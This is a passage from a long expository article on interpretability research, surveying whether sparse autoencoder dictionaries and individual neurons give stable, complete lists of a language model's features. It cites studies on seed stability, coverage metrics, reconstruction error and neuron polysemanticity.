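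### Training the same SAE twice

Uniqueness is easier to test. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their starting weights. Since latents have no natural order, they matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one, using an algorithm that maximizes the average similarity between partners. They matched once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

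The two runs shared only 30% of their latents when each had about 131,000 on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, and 42% when each had about 33,000 on an MLP of the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an average run's latents appeared in no other run. Many of these unshared latents were hard to interpret, but some had excellent descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its partner in the other run had almost nothing in common with it, so a list made from that other SAE alone would have lacked this entry.

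Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. The second result is some evidence against the hope that SAEs will converge on the true features as they grow.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked which latents come back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent i in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. Calling this count X_i, they estimated the latent's reappearance probability as

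p_i = X_i / 95

A latent with a match in 76 of the other runs has a reappearance probability of 0.8. The mean probability was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. About half had a probability of at least 0.95, which Gerasimov and colleagues call stable, and about 10% had a probability of at most 0.05, which they call unstable. The mean is much higher than the overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, but the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder directions to match.

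Stability also depends on the design of the SAE. These are their results for three designs with similar numbers of active latents per token.

| SAE design | Active latents per token | Variation explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The oldest design gives the most reproducible list but the worst reconstruction. More training reduces the share of unstable features in TopK SAEs, but that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

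The unstable latents have little effect on the model's average behavior. They fire less often than stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Reconstruction barely changed and next-token prediction got only slightly worse, while removing far fewer stable latents did much more damage. The descriptions of unstable latents mention substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents, which more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles. These results are reassuring about the typical unstable latent, but less so about rare ones, which hardly affect an average.

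Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different runs have different directions but span much the same part of activation space. The subspace that best fits the unstable latents of one run also fits those of another run well. To see how this could happen, the researchers made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found the plane, but the features in it had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25.

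They do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. The shared subspace in GPT-2 also has far more dimensions than a plane. By their measure, the unstable latents span about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Knowing that a latent lies in this subspace therefore narrows down its direction only a little.

These studies compare directions, but two latents can have the same direction and fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared the effects of removing latents. Li trained SAEs on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors, removed a latent, and recorded how the model's output changed. Li then did the same with the matching latent in an SAE trained from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most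 half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

Some latents have the same function in both runs, but the share varies too much to give a general figure. Li's SAEs each trained on only 4,000 images, and more data might make them more similar, as longer training did for Paulo and Belrose's SAEs.

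### Features that need more than one dimension

Results may differ between seeds because some features aren't single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for this. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if some rotation and shift separates it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Otherwise, it is irreducible. For example, latitude and longitude might separate as independent parts, and breeds of dog as parts that are never active together.

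Points on a circle are an example. Their two coordinates are usually both active, and they are not independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions and found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The days of the week lie around one of them in calendar order, and the months around another. Experiments showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles when they add days to a weekday or months to a month.

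Two dimensions are enough to hold the circle, but an SAE tends to learn many latents that each cover part of it. If it used only two, both would have to be active for most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages. This tendency to split the circle is also one reason larger dictionaries may keep producing more entries.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two clean ways of representing a curved feature. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole curve, and the same group fires for every point. In tiling, each latent covers its own stretch. They found that real SAEs tend to mix the two, with many redundant latents firing at once, which they call dilution. Someone who inspects one of these latents alone may see no pattern or a false one.

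They also point out that the same curve can have many equally good sets of latents. For example, three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane can rebuild any point on a circle exactly, with at most two active at a time. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives a second set that can do the same. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, the second set is as accurate and as sparse as the first. But each direction in the first set has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its nearest neighbours in the second, so under the 0.7 rule the two sets would share no latents.

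The weekdays may be a poor example of this ambiguity. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between the days represent anything in a model. They moved Llama-3.1-8B's activation vector around the circle at an early layer, and the model's behaviour changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. Engels and colleagues had suggested that positions between two days might represent the time of day, since phrases such as "early morning" shift the vector towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most about 6 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move off the circle, in a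 direction associated with late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

If the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle, a list with one latent per day is more natural than any rotated version. Gupta and colleagues don't fully understand why some regions are less sensitive to change, but they say the seven weekday tokens explain part of the pattern. They also expect this pattern to be more likely for a concept with seven values than for a continuous one such as colour. Bhalla and colleagues found that colours lie on a curved surface in the same model. If a feature varied smoothly over such a surface, an SAE could place its latents much more freely.

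### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

The 2023 study of a one-layer model found that an SAE gives far less interpretable latents when the model's weights are random. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on versions whose weights were replaced with random numbers of similar size. They then had a language model describe a sample of latents from each SAE and scored the descriptions.

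The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially for the larger models. When the researchers fed a trained model random vectors in place of its tokens, as a control, the descriptions did little better than chance. So the scores do measure something, but much of it may come from the sparse structure of the text, which a random network may pass along.

This undermines the common argument that a dictionary must contain the model's own features because its latents have accurate descriptions. But the latents of trained and random models still differ. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each latent. In the random models, latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer, while in the trained models they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the model were building more abstract features.

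When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, many latents still had accurate descriptions, but a much smaller share reappeared across seeds than in a trained model. The stable latents in a trained model therefore seem to reflect something the model learned. They could still divide features in the wrong places, because absorption lowers the training loss and so could cause the same error in separate runs.

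### Three views of what the entries are

Some researchers think that there is a true list and that SAEs are an imperfect way of finding it. This view has some mathematical support. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) reviews a classical condition based on the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If every vector combines at most m directions and the spark is greater than 2m, only one combination that sparse can produce each vector. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs recover the true features themselves if those features are extremely sparse and don't overlap.

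Real models may not meet these conditions. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so a dictionary that puts three latents in one plane has a spark of at most 3, and the guarantee covers only vectors with one active latent. General and specific features, such as "starts with S" and the word "short", overlap by definition. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet the conditions for a unique answer, and the usual encoder may be too simple to find that answer even if they do. Much of the theory also assumes that a particular process generates the data from true factors, according to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026). Such theorems can show that an SAE would find a true list if one existed, but not that a language model has one.

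The best empirical support for this view is that half of the latents in GPT-2 are stable across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, used the ones most likely to reappear as the starting point for a new SAE, and trained it briefly. The new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed the activations about as well, so better methods can remove some of the disagreement between runs.

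On a second view, the real units are subspaces or curved shapes, and the individual latents are an arbitrary way of covering them. Bhalla and colleagues argue that researchers should treat geometric objects as basic units alongside single directions. This would explain why two runs can produce different latents that span the same space, and why changing one latent often fails to steer a model cleanly. But many single directions recur in nearly every run, so the claim that only subspaces are real seems too strong. Subspaces are also harder to list. Bhalla and colleagues group latents by how often they fire together, and they consider this method unreliable when latents respond to a mixture of things.

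Paulo and Belrose take a third view, that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features a model truly uses. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, but they give similar practical advice, which is to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

The third view fits today's dictionaries best. San Francisco can be one entry or eleven, and a better training method would not settle which, because both describe the model correctly at different levels of detail. A hierarchy that recorded both levels might be a more plausible candidate for a single correct inventory than any flat list. The choice of entries still isn't arbitrary, because half of the GPT-2 latents reappear in almost every run and some dictionaries clearly miss features that others find.

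### One dictionary for several models

If the entries reflected something general about language and the world, different models might be able to share them. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, all from different developers (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3). The models have vectors of different lengths, so each has its own encoder and decoder, and a shared latent has a different direction in each model. The models also split text into tokens differently, so the researchers lined up stretches of tokens that covered the same words.

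During training, each model's encoder scores the latents for the same piece of text. Half of the time, the SAE adds up the scores and keeps the latents with the highest totals. The other half, it keeps the latents with the highest scores from one randomly chosen model. It then uses each model's latent strengths to help rebuild the activations of all four models.

The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variation as separate dictionaries. On the same text, a shared latent's strengths in different models were 1.8 times as strongly correlated as those of latents matched between separate SAEs. Researchers could also add new models after freezing the dictionary. When they trained only the encoder, decoder and baseline values for a version of Qwen3.5 with a partly different architecture, it reached 97% of the reconstruction quality of that model's own SAE.

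Descriptions also carried over between models. Only about 17% of the latents had a shared description that clearly fitted at least one model, but those descriptions fitted all four models well on average. This could save a lot of labelling, since a new model could start with existing descriptions.

The shared dictionary is weaker evidence that the four models have the same features. The training objective pushes the models to use the same latents, so some agreement is inevitable, and a different shared dictionary might have worked equally well. Three runs with different seeds gave almost identical reconstruction quality, but Leask and colleagues' colour and shape example shows how two dictionaries with different entries can be equally accurate. Ognev and colleagues also found that when a latent fires is more consistent across models than what it does. Scores for how well a latent steers a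 model's output had an average correlation of 0.48 between models. They caution that the dictionary does not have one concept per latent, and report two separate latents for the word "United".

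## How much of a network the lists cover

A dictionary can have accurate entries and still leave out much of what a model represents. Nobody can measure the missing share directly, because nobody knows how many features a language model has. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that researchers choose a dictionary's size, which is distinct from the number of features in the model. A low share of dead latents only means that most of the dictionary is in use. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures of coverage, which can produce very different results for the same dictionary.

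### Three measures of coverage

Explained variance measures how closely an SAE rebuilds the activation vectors:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x is an activation vector, x̂ is its reconstruction and x̄ is the average of all the activation vectors. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs x̄ scores 0. The three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet each explained at least 65% of the variance.

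Loss recovered measures how well the model still works with the reconstruction in place of the real vector. A language model's loss is a number for how badly it predicts the next token, so lower is better. Researchers measure the loss of the normal model, the loss with the reconstruction substituted at one layer, and the loss with zeros substituted there. They then compute

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_normal) / (L_zero − L_normal)

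A perfect reconstruction again scores 1, and an SAE that outputs only zeros scores 0. The 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported for their one-layer model is this kind of score.

Concept coverage is the share of known concepts that have an entry. It is the measure closest to what users of an inventory want to know, but it depends on who picks the concepts. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used a version of it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. Larger dictionaries for GPT-2 Small generally did better, but the researchers acknowledge that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

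### High scores with much left out

Explained variance can be misleading when most of the variation lies in one direction. Many language models have massive activations, which are extremely large values that a few dimensions take on certain tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Only about 0.11% of the total variance lies outside that direction, so missing a third of it lowers the explained variance by only 0.04 percentage points. Qwen is an extreme case. In the *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries, the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the unexplained share overall.

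Loss recovered can be misleading because it compares the reconstruction with zeros. Replacing the residual stream with zeros removes everything the earlier layers computed, so the model's predictions become terrible. Suppose a model's loss is 2 normally, 12 with zeros and 2.18 with the reconstruction. The SAE then recovers 98.2% of the loss, even though a rise of 0.18 may make a language model significantly worse.

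OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this measure. To put the damage on a more natural scale, Gao and colleagues asked how much computing power it would take to train a model with the same loss from scratch. With the reconstruction substituted at a single layer, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The 10% is not the share of GPT-4's features that the dictionary contains, because loss falls slowly as training compute grows, and so a fairly small rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute.

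Researchers need artificial data, where they know every feature, to check these scores against the true share of features found. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and matched the number of active latents to the number of active features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs only 7–9%.

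The SAEs found almost only the most frequent features, which helps explain the gap. In this data, the most frequent 9% of features account for roughly 60% of the times any feature is active, so an SAE can explain most of the variance without learning the rest. SAEs can also miss features that aren't rare. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but a related design called BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance.

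Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B while forcing each latent's direction to stay near its random starting value. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary ones. The restriction was fairly loose, since each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, but the result is another reason not to use explained variance as a measure of how many features an SAE has found.

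*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger test, on artificial data with 16,384 features, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time, reconstructed the vectors best but recovered features poorly. The best at recovering features were Matryoshka SAEs, despite their poor reconstruction. No design recovered the features perfectly, even though the data had the clean directions that SAEs assume.

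The SAEs in that test had only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect real dictionaries to be smaller than the number of features in a language model. Even a perfect SAE of this size could list at most a quarter of the features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data and assumes that such an SAE learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features and leaves out the other 12,288. Nobody can yet calculate this share for a real language model.

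### The search for London boroughs

The best-known test of concept coverage on a large model is from 2024. Templeton and colleagues looked for concepts in their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries as follows:

1. They gave the model a phrase that named the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents fired on the last token.
2. They took the five latents that fired most strongly and had the model write a description of each.
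3. A person judged whether any of the descriptions gave the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to.

The last step was fairly strict. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would not count, but one for mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, would just barely count.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found entries for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs in their largest dictionary, which has 34 million latents. They found none for the other 13 or so. The test may have missed some entries, since a borough's latent could have ranked just below the five strongest or fired on a different token. The dictionary also covers only the model's middle layer.

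The researchers then examined which concepts get an entry. They chose 100–200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), all with one-word names that rarely mean anything else. They then counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common concepts almost always had an entry, and rare ones usually did not. The counts are imperfect because, for example, a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb.

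In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having an entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. The total number of latents was a worse guide to this frequency because many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Alive latents | One over the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
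| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many alive ones. Close to half of the concepts are missing even at the frequency in the last column.

### A dictionary with a billion alive latents

If this pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. At the survival rate of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, researchers would have to train about 2.8 billion latents to get that many. Better training would lower the total. Gao and colleagues kept 93% of their 16 million GPT-4 latents alive, and at that rate 1.1 billion would be enough.

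For a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions, the encoder and decoder of a dictionary with 2.8 billion latents would contain about 56 trillion numbers, and the dictionary would cover only one layer.

The training data would have to grow too. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs some fixed number of examples to learn a feature, the number of training tokens must grow in proportion to the number of features. If an SAE needed 1,000 examples, it would take a trillion tokens to learn a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. OpenAI trained its GPT-4 SAE on 40 billion tokens, in which such a concept would occur about 40 times.

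Gao and colleagues measured slower growth. In their GPT-4 experiments, the number of tokens an SAE needed before it stopped improving rose roughly as the dictionary size to the power 0.65, so a dictionary 100 times larger needed about 20 times as many tokens. They point out that this cannot continue forever, because the data per latent would shrink towards zero. They measured improvement by reconstruction error, so rare features may need more data than this suggests.

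The compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of tokens. Going from 12 million alive latents to a billion, about 83 times as many, would take roughly 7,000 times as much compute if the number of tokens grew in proportion. Templeton and colleagues think they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in the middle layer. They expect finding all the features in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training the model did. OpenAI suggests that fully mapping the concepts in a leading model may take billions or trillions of features.

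The billion-latent figure is a rough extrapolation from three dictionaries and a few hundred one-word names to dictionaries more than 80 times larger than any tested. Even counting the alive latents would be harder at that scale. The researchers called a latent dead if it did not fire in 10 million tokens, but a latent that fires once in a billion tokens has only about a 1% chance of firing in a sample that small.

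The SAE's training data closely resembled the model's, so the results also can't show whether the SAE finds a concept only if it is common in the model's data or whether being common in the SAE's data is enough. If the SAE's data is what matters, researchers could find rare concepts by training the SAE on texts that contain more of them.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and compared them with the general-purpose SAEs from *Gemma Scope*. The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more variance and had features for topics such as infectious mononucleosis and the loss of taste. The general-purpose features for medical text included some for the words "often", "a" and "an". Training on a single subject looks like a good approach for someone who knows which subject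 to study. Covering a whole network this way would require many such SAEs, and the inventory would still lack rare concepts from any subject that nobody thought to include.

### Concepts without an entry of their own

A dictionary may still represent a concept that has no entry of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that an SAE can express one concept through several latents. If it has a latent for "in New York state" and another for "large non-capital city", the two together could pick out New York City. The dictionary may then rebuild the activation vector well even though no single latent stands for the city.

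Some evidence from image models supports this. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched SAE latents to labelled attributes in photographs of birds, and groups of latents consistently matched the attributes better than single latents did. But the matching scores of untrained SAEs also rose steadily with dictionary size, so a large dictionary will contain some good matches by chance. Groups of latents also didn't match every rare attribute well. Very few of the photographs showed birds with purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for that attribute had them.

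So the share of concepts with their own entry probably understates how much information a dictionary holds. But an inventory is less useful if readers must work out the combinations themselves. In the New York example, the same two latents would also fit Buffalo, so telling the cities apart would take a third latent or a difference in how strongly the two activate. A reader searching the descriptions would not find an entry for either city.

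### What the reconstruction leaves over

An SAE's error is x − x̂, the difference between an activation vector x and the SAE's reconstruction of it, x̂. Some researchers call this error dark matter. It might consist of ordinary features that the dictionary hasn't learned, in which case larger dictionaries should reduce it, or of something that an SAE can't represent well at any size.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate these possibilities using published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. If the error contains missing features with their own directions, a linear formula should predict much of it from the original activation vector. They fitted such a formula on 150,000 vectors and tested it on another 97,000. It predicted about half of the error, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs.

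The researchers call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers, when the number of active latents was fixed, larger dictionaries had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. This suggests that larger dictionaries pick up missing features, but that some error will remain however large they get. Gao and colleagues had found similar evidence in their GPT-2 and GPT-4 dictionaries. A formula fitted the errors much better when it included a constant that would remain at any dictionary size. They suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise or other kinds of structure.

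Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, so the nonlinear part may still contain some ordinary features. Adding each part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise.

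Attempts to shrink the error have had mixed results:

- Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that searches for better strengths for each vector. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.
- They also tried to predict the error from the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model, which accounted for up to about 10% of it.
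- The medical SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues left a smaller error with less linear structure, as one would expect if they had learned features that the general SAEs missed.
- Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9%, so roughly 22% of that variance was still unexplained. In the other models they tested, the reduction was only 0.8–4.9%.

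The last method also made the most important latents much more reproducible across training runs, so some of the disagreement between dictionaries comes from the same massive activations that distort explained variance. But in every case a substantial error remains, which charts of how latents affect one another have to include as unexplained "error nodes".

### When extra latents find nothing new

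The billion-latent estimate assumes that larger dictionaries use their extra latents for new concepts. But an SAE can also use them to divide a curved feature, such as the circle of weekdays, into ever smaller pieces. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analysed whether this could stop larger dictionaries from finding rare features.

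They treat training as a decision about where to put each latent. If feature i is present on a fraction p_i of tokens and has n_i latents, the average loss is

Σ p_i L_i(n_i)

where L_i(n_i) is the remaining loss on that feature when it is present. A simple on-or-off feature needs just one latent, and any more would be wasted. If all features were like this, a dictionary of N latents would list the N most frequent features. On a curved feature, each extra latent may reduce the loss a little further.

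Suppose a curved feature is present on one token in ten, and another latent for it would reduce the loss on those tokens by 0.0001. This would lower the average loss by 0.00001. A latent for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens could reduce the loss on those tokens by at most 1, which would lower the average by at most 0.000001. The training loss is therefore lower if the SAE uses its next latent for the curved feature, even though the dictionary already covers that feature and has no latent for the rare concept.

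To see what happens as dictionaries grow, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to 1/n^β. A large α means that frequencies fall off quickly, and a small β means that extra latents keep helping for a long time. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

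N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary 100 times larger finds only about 25 times as many features. A single curved feature can cause this problem. In one simulation, where the most common feature was curved and the rest were simple, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Real SAEs may not behave this way. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial points that all lay on the surface of a sphere, the loss sometimes kept falling as they added latents, up to at least 10,000. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be present more or less strongly, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. The researchers consider the varied points more realistic and call this result probably the strongest argument against the problem. They also found few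 latents in *Gemma Scope* dictionaries that pointed in almost the same direction as another.

They leave the question open because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of the features in a language model. The Claude 3 Sonnet results seem to be mild evidence against the worst case. The frequency a concept needed to get an entry fell as fast as the number of alive latents rose, up to 12 million latents. It should have fallen more slowly if most new latents had gone to curved features that the dictionary already covered. But that test used named things such as cities and foods, and it can't rule out the problem in dictionaries a hundred times larger.

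## Neurons as a ready-made list

Unlike the entries of an SAE dictionary, which depend on its size, its sparsity penalty and even its random seed, a model's neurons don't depend on any choice by the analyst. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 442,368 neurons, with 12,288 in each of its 36 layers. Their outputs add up exactly to what the MLP blocks write to the residual stream, so they leave no reconstruction error. Some researchers therefore argue that the list already exists and only the descriptions are missing.

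A list of this size is short enough to test in full. The website *Neuron Persona Library* tested each neuron in Qwen3-8B by adding its output vector to the residual stream and asking the model "Who are you?", then asking again with the vector subtracted. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. When the vector for neuron 271 of layer 7 was added, the model said it was a smallpox virus. The added vectors were up to 1.25 times as long as the stream's typical vector, which is presumably far more than one neuron normally contributes, so the replies are weak evidence of a neuron's everyday role.

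Researchers have also used language models to describe all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Researchers disagree about whether a short description of a neuron can be accurate.

### What a modern neuron computes

Many recent language models, including the Qwen and Llama models, use SwiGLU neurons. A SwiGLU neuron takes two dot products with the incoming vector x, called the gate and the up value, and combines them into one activation:

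a = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth version of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The neuron then multiplies its fixed output vector w by a and adds the result to the stream.

| Gate | Up value | Activation | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 | Adds w strongly |
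| 4 | −3 | −11.8 | Subtracts w strongly |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 | Almost none |
| −4 | −3 | 0.2 | Almost none |

When the gate is open, the neuron can push the stream in either of two opposite directions, which researchers call its poles. The two poles may mean different things. If each needs its own description, the list for Qwen3-8B has 884,736 entries.

### The case against neurons in 2023

In the blind comparison by Bricken and colleagues, the median neuron of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14. The same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI used language models to explain the neurons of other language models. By the project's loosest measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

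Superposition was the usual explanation for neurons with several meanings, but a neuron can have several meanings without it. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* is about this distinction. Bricken and colleagues use a model with a single neuron, which is either on or off, to show how this can happen. Exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, is present at any time, and each calls for a different next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token.

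- If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty. The other three quarters of the time it has to guess among three tokens, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose between. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The model does better when its neuron responds to two features. Bricken and colleagues also trained real models with so few active neurons that superposition was impossible, and the neurons still had mixed meanings. They concluded that no change of architecture would give every neuron in a language model a single meaning.

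This argument doesn't show that the meanings have to be unrelated. The four features in the example have nothing in common, so pairing A with B is no better than pairing A with C. But suppose A and B call for the same token. If one neuron fires on both, the loss is zero half the time and ln 2 the other half, an average of about 0.35, while pairing A with C still gives 0.69. When a model is short of neurons, grouping related features can therefore lower its loss. Neurons that group related features would be much easier to describe than neurons that respond to arbitrary mixtures, and the studies of 2026 mostly argue that real neurons are the easier kind.

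### A second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata's October 2026 essay, which he presents as an informal working hypothesis, begins with InceptionV1. He now thinks its neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V shape found in both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

Cammarata also withdraws the best-known example of superposition in that network. In this circuit, the network seemed to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons in the next layer, storing it for later neurons to use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. It was the only such circuit he and Olah showed, and he knows of no other published example.

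The last layer of InceptionV1 was the most difficult exception to account for, because almost none of its neurons made sense. Cammarata attributes this to architectural flaws that overloaded the later layers and to weak tools for inspecting them. When he retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, he found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Larger versions used several neurons for the kinds of car that a single neuron covered in small versions, much as larger SAE dictionaries split a San Francisco feature into narrower ones.

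The retraining is better evidence than the new reading of the cat and car neuron because it changes the suspected cause, and the neurons then become easy to interpret. However, it was done on an image classifier, and it relies on Cammarata's own judgment of whether a neuron is easy to interpret.

He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron keeps its old meanings and acquires new ones that develop from them. One language-model neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

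However, a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so this explanation could account for nearly any mixture after the fact. It is convincing when someone has tracked the neuron through training, but it is a guess for a finished model with no saved training history. Cammarata tracked the least interpretable neurons he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1, and reports that they gradually spread to neighbouring features.

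His figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main function, though many of these also have closely related minor ones. He estimates that about 7% have two related functions and that about 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

In the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because a person could know what each neuron responds to and still have little idea how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer. Potts's objection was stronger in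 October than it is now, because Cammarata's colleagues at the AI company Goodfire have since published measurements.

### How few neurons matter on one token

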